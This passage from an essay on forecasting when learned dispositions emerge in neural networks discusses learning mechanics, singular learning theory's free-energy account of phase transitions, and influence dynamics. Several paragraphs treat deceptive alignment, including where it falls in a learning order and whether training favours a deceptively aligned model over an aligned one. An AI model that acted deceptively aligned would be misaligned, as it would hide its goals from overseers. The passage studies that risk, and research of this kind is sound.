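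Critics doubt the usefulness of such a theory more than its existence. So far it has mostly explained things that experimenters already knew. Its main practical success is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as models get larger, which engineers could also have found by trial and error. It also does not address which algorithm a particular network has learned, which an auditor looking for a hidden goal would need to know. Simon and colleagues leave that question to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a trained network produce its behavior. They compare interpretability to biology and their own field, learning mechanics, to physics. On that division, researchers forecasting a disposition would need interpretability to identify what it consists of inside the network and learning mechanics to predict when it forms.

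The most direct attempt at such a forecast remains Riché's forum post, *Rambling about Forecasting the order in which functions are learned by NN*. Besides frequency and the number of parts, Riché considers how much more reward an ability earns than a simple rule of thumb would. Riché places a general model of the world early in the order, short-term planning and deceptive alignment in the middle, and long-term planning late.

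A commenter objected that deceptive alignment should not come before long-term planning in this order, because it is useful only to a model that pursues long-term goals. Riché replied that the forecast concerned when each ability begins to work far outside its training examples, not when it first appears. That doesn't really answer the objection, since deception that generalizes widely would presumably still need long-term planning to be useful. Any ranking that scores abilities separately can place an ability ahead of something it depends on, and the linear theory has the same weakness.

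### Singular learning theory

A rival account of why networks learn in stages starts from the shape of the error surface around a solution. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. For a region of weight settings whose best solution has an average loss $L$ on $n$ examples, the theory defines a free energy of approximately

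$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

and an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all weight settings by how well they explain the data, concentrates where $F$ is lowest. The number $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the best. In an ordinary bowl with $d$ dimensions it is $d/2$. It is lower if the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss, and so a low $\lambda$ indicates a simple solution.

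For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.3 and a $\lambda$ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.2 and a $\lambda$ of 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 369 and 545, so the learner favors the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, they are about 3,092 and 2,461, so it favors the complex one. The switch comes at about 3,200 examples. Hoogland calls this a phase transition. The term fits better here than for a drop in a linear network, because the favored solution changes from one region to a separate one as $n$ crosses a critical value.

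This theory describes learning as the number of examples grows, whereas a training run moves through steps, a gap Hoogland acknowledges. The approach is to model gradient descent as if it were Bayesian learning and then check whether the predictions hold in real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and predicts stages there too, from simple policies that earn far less than the best possible reward to complex ones that come closer to it. These predictions give the order of the stages but not how many steps each one takes.

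Both theories apply to a deep linear network. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained one on a small family tree of living things and measured how each example affected the network's error on the others at every stage. Training on "dog" reduced the error on "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but increased it later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. The influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. They confirmed this by leaving an example out for short periods of training, which harmed the network most at the predicted peak.

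For dispositions, this suggests that the same document could encourage honesty at one point in training and discourage it at another, so a forecast would have to account for the order of the data as well as its content. *Patterning*, a 2026 paper in the same tradition, uses related measurements to connect training data to the structures that form inside a network. Its larger aim is to reverse the usual direction of interpretability by choosing data that produce a desired structure.

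Singular learning theory has a practical drawback for forecasting. Finding a switching point from the free energy requires the loss and the learning coefficient of both solutions, which researchers normally estimate around weights that a training run has already reached. In the linear theory, they can calculate a mode's strength from the data before any training.

If an aligned model and a deceptively aligned one behave identically in training, the formula gives no switching point between them, because their losses are equal and the $nL$ terms cancel. The learner then favors the model with the smaller $\lambda$ at every $n$, by a margin that grows with $\ln n$. This resembles Hubinger's argument that training will favor whichever kind of model is simpler, except that $\lambda$ is a definite measure of simplicity and his is intuitive. Nobody knows the value of $\lambda$ for either kind of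 model.
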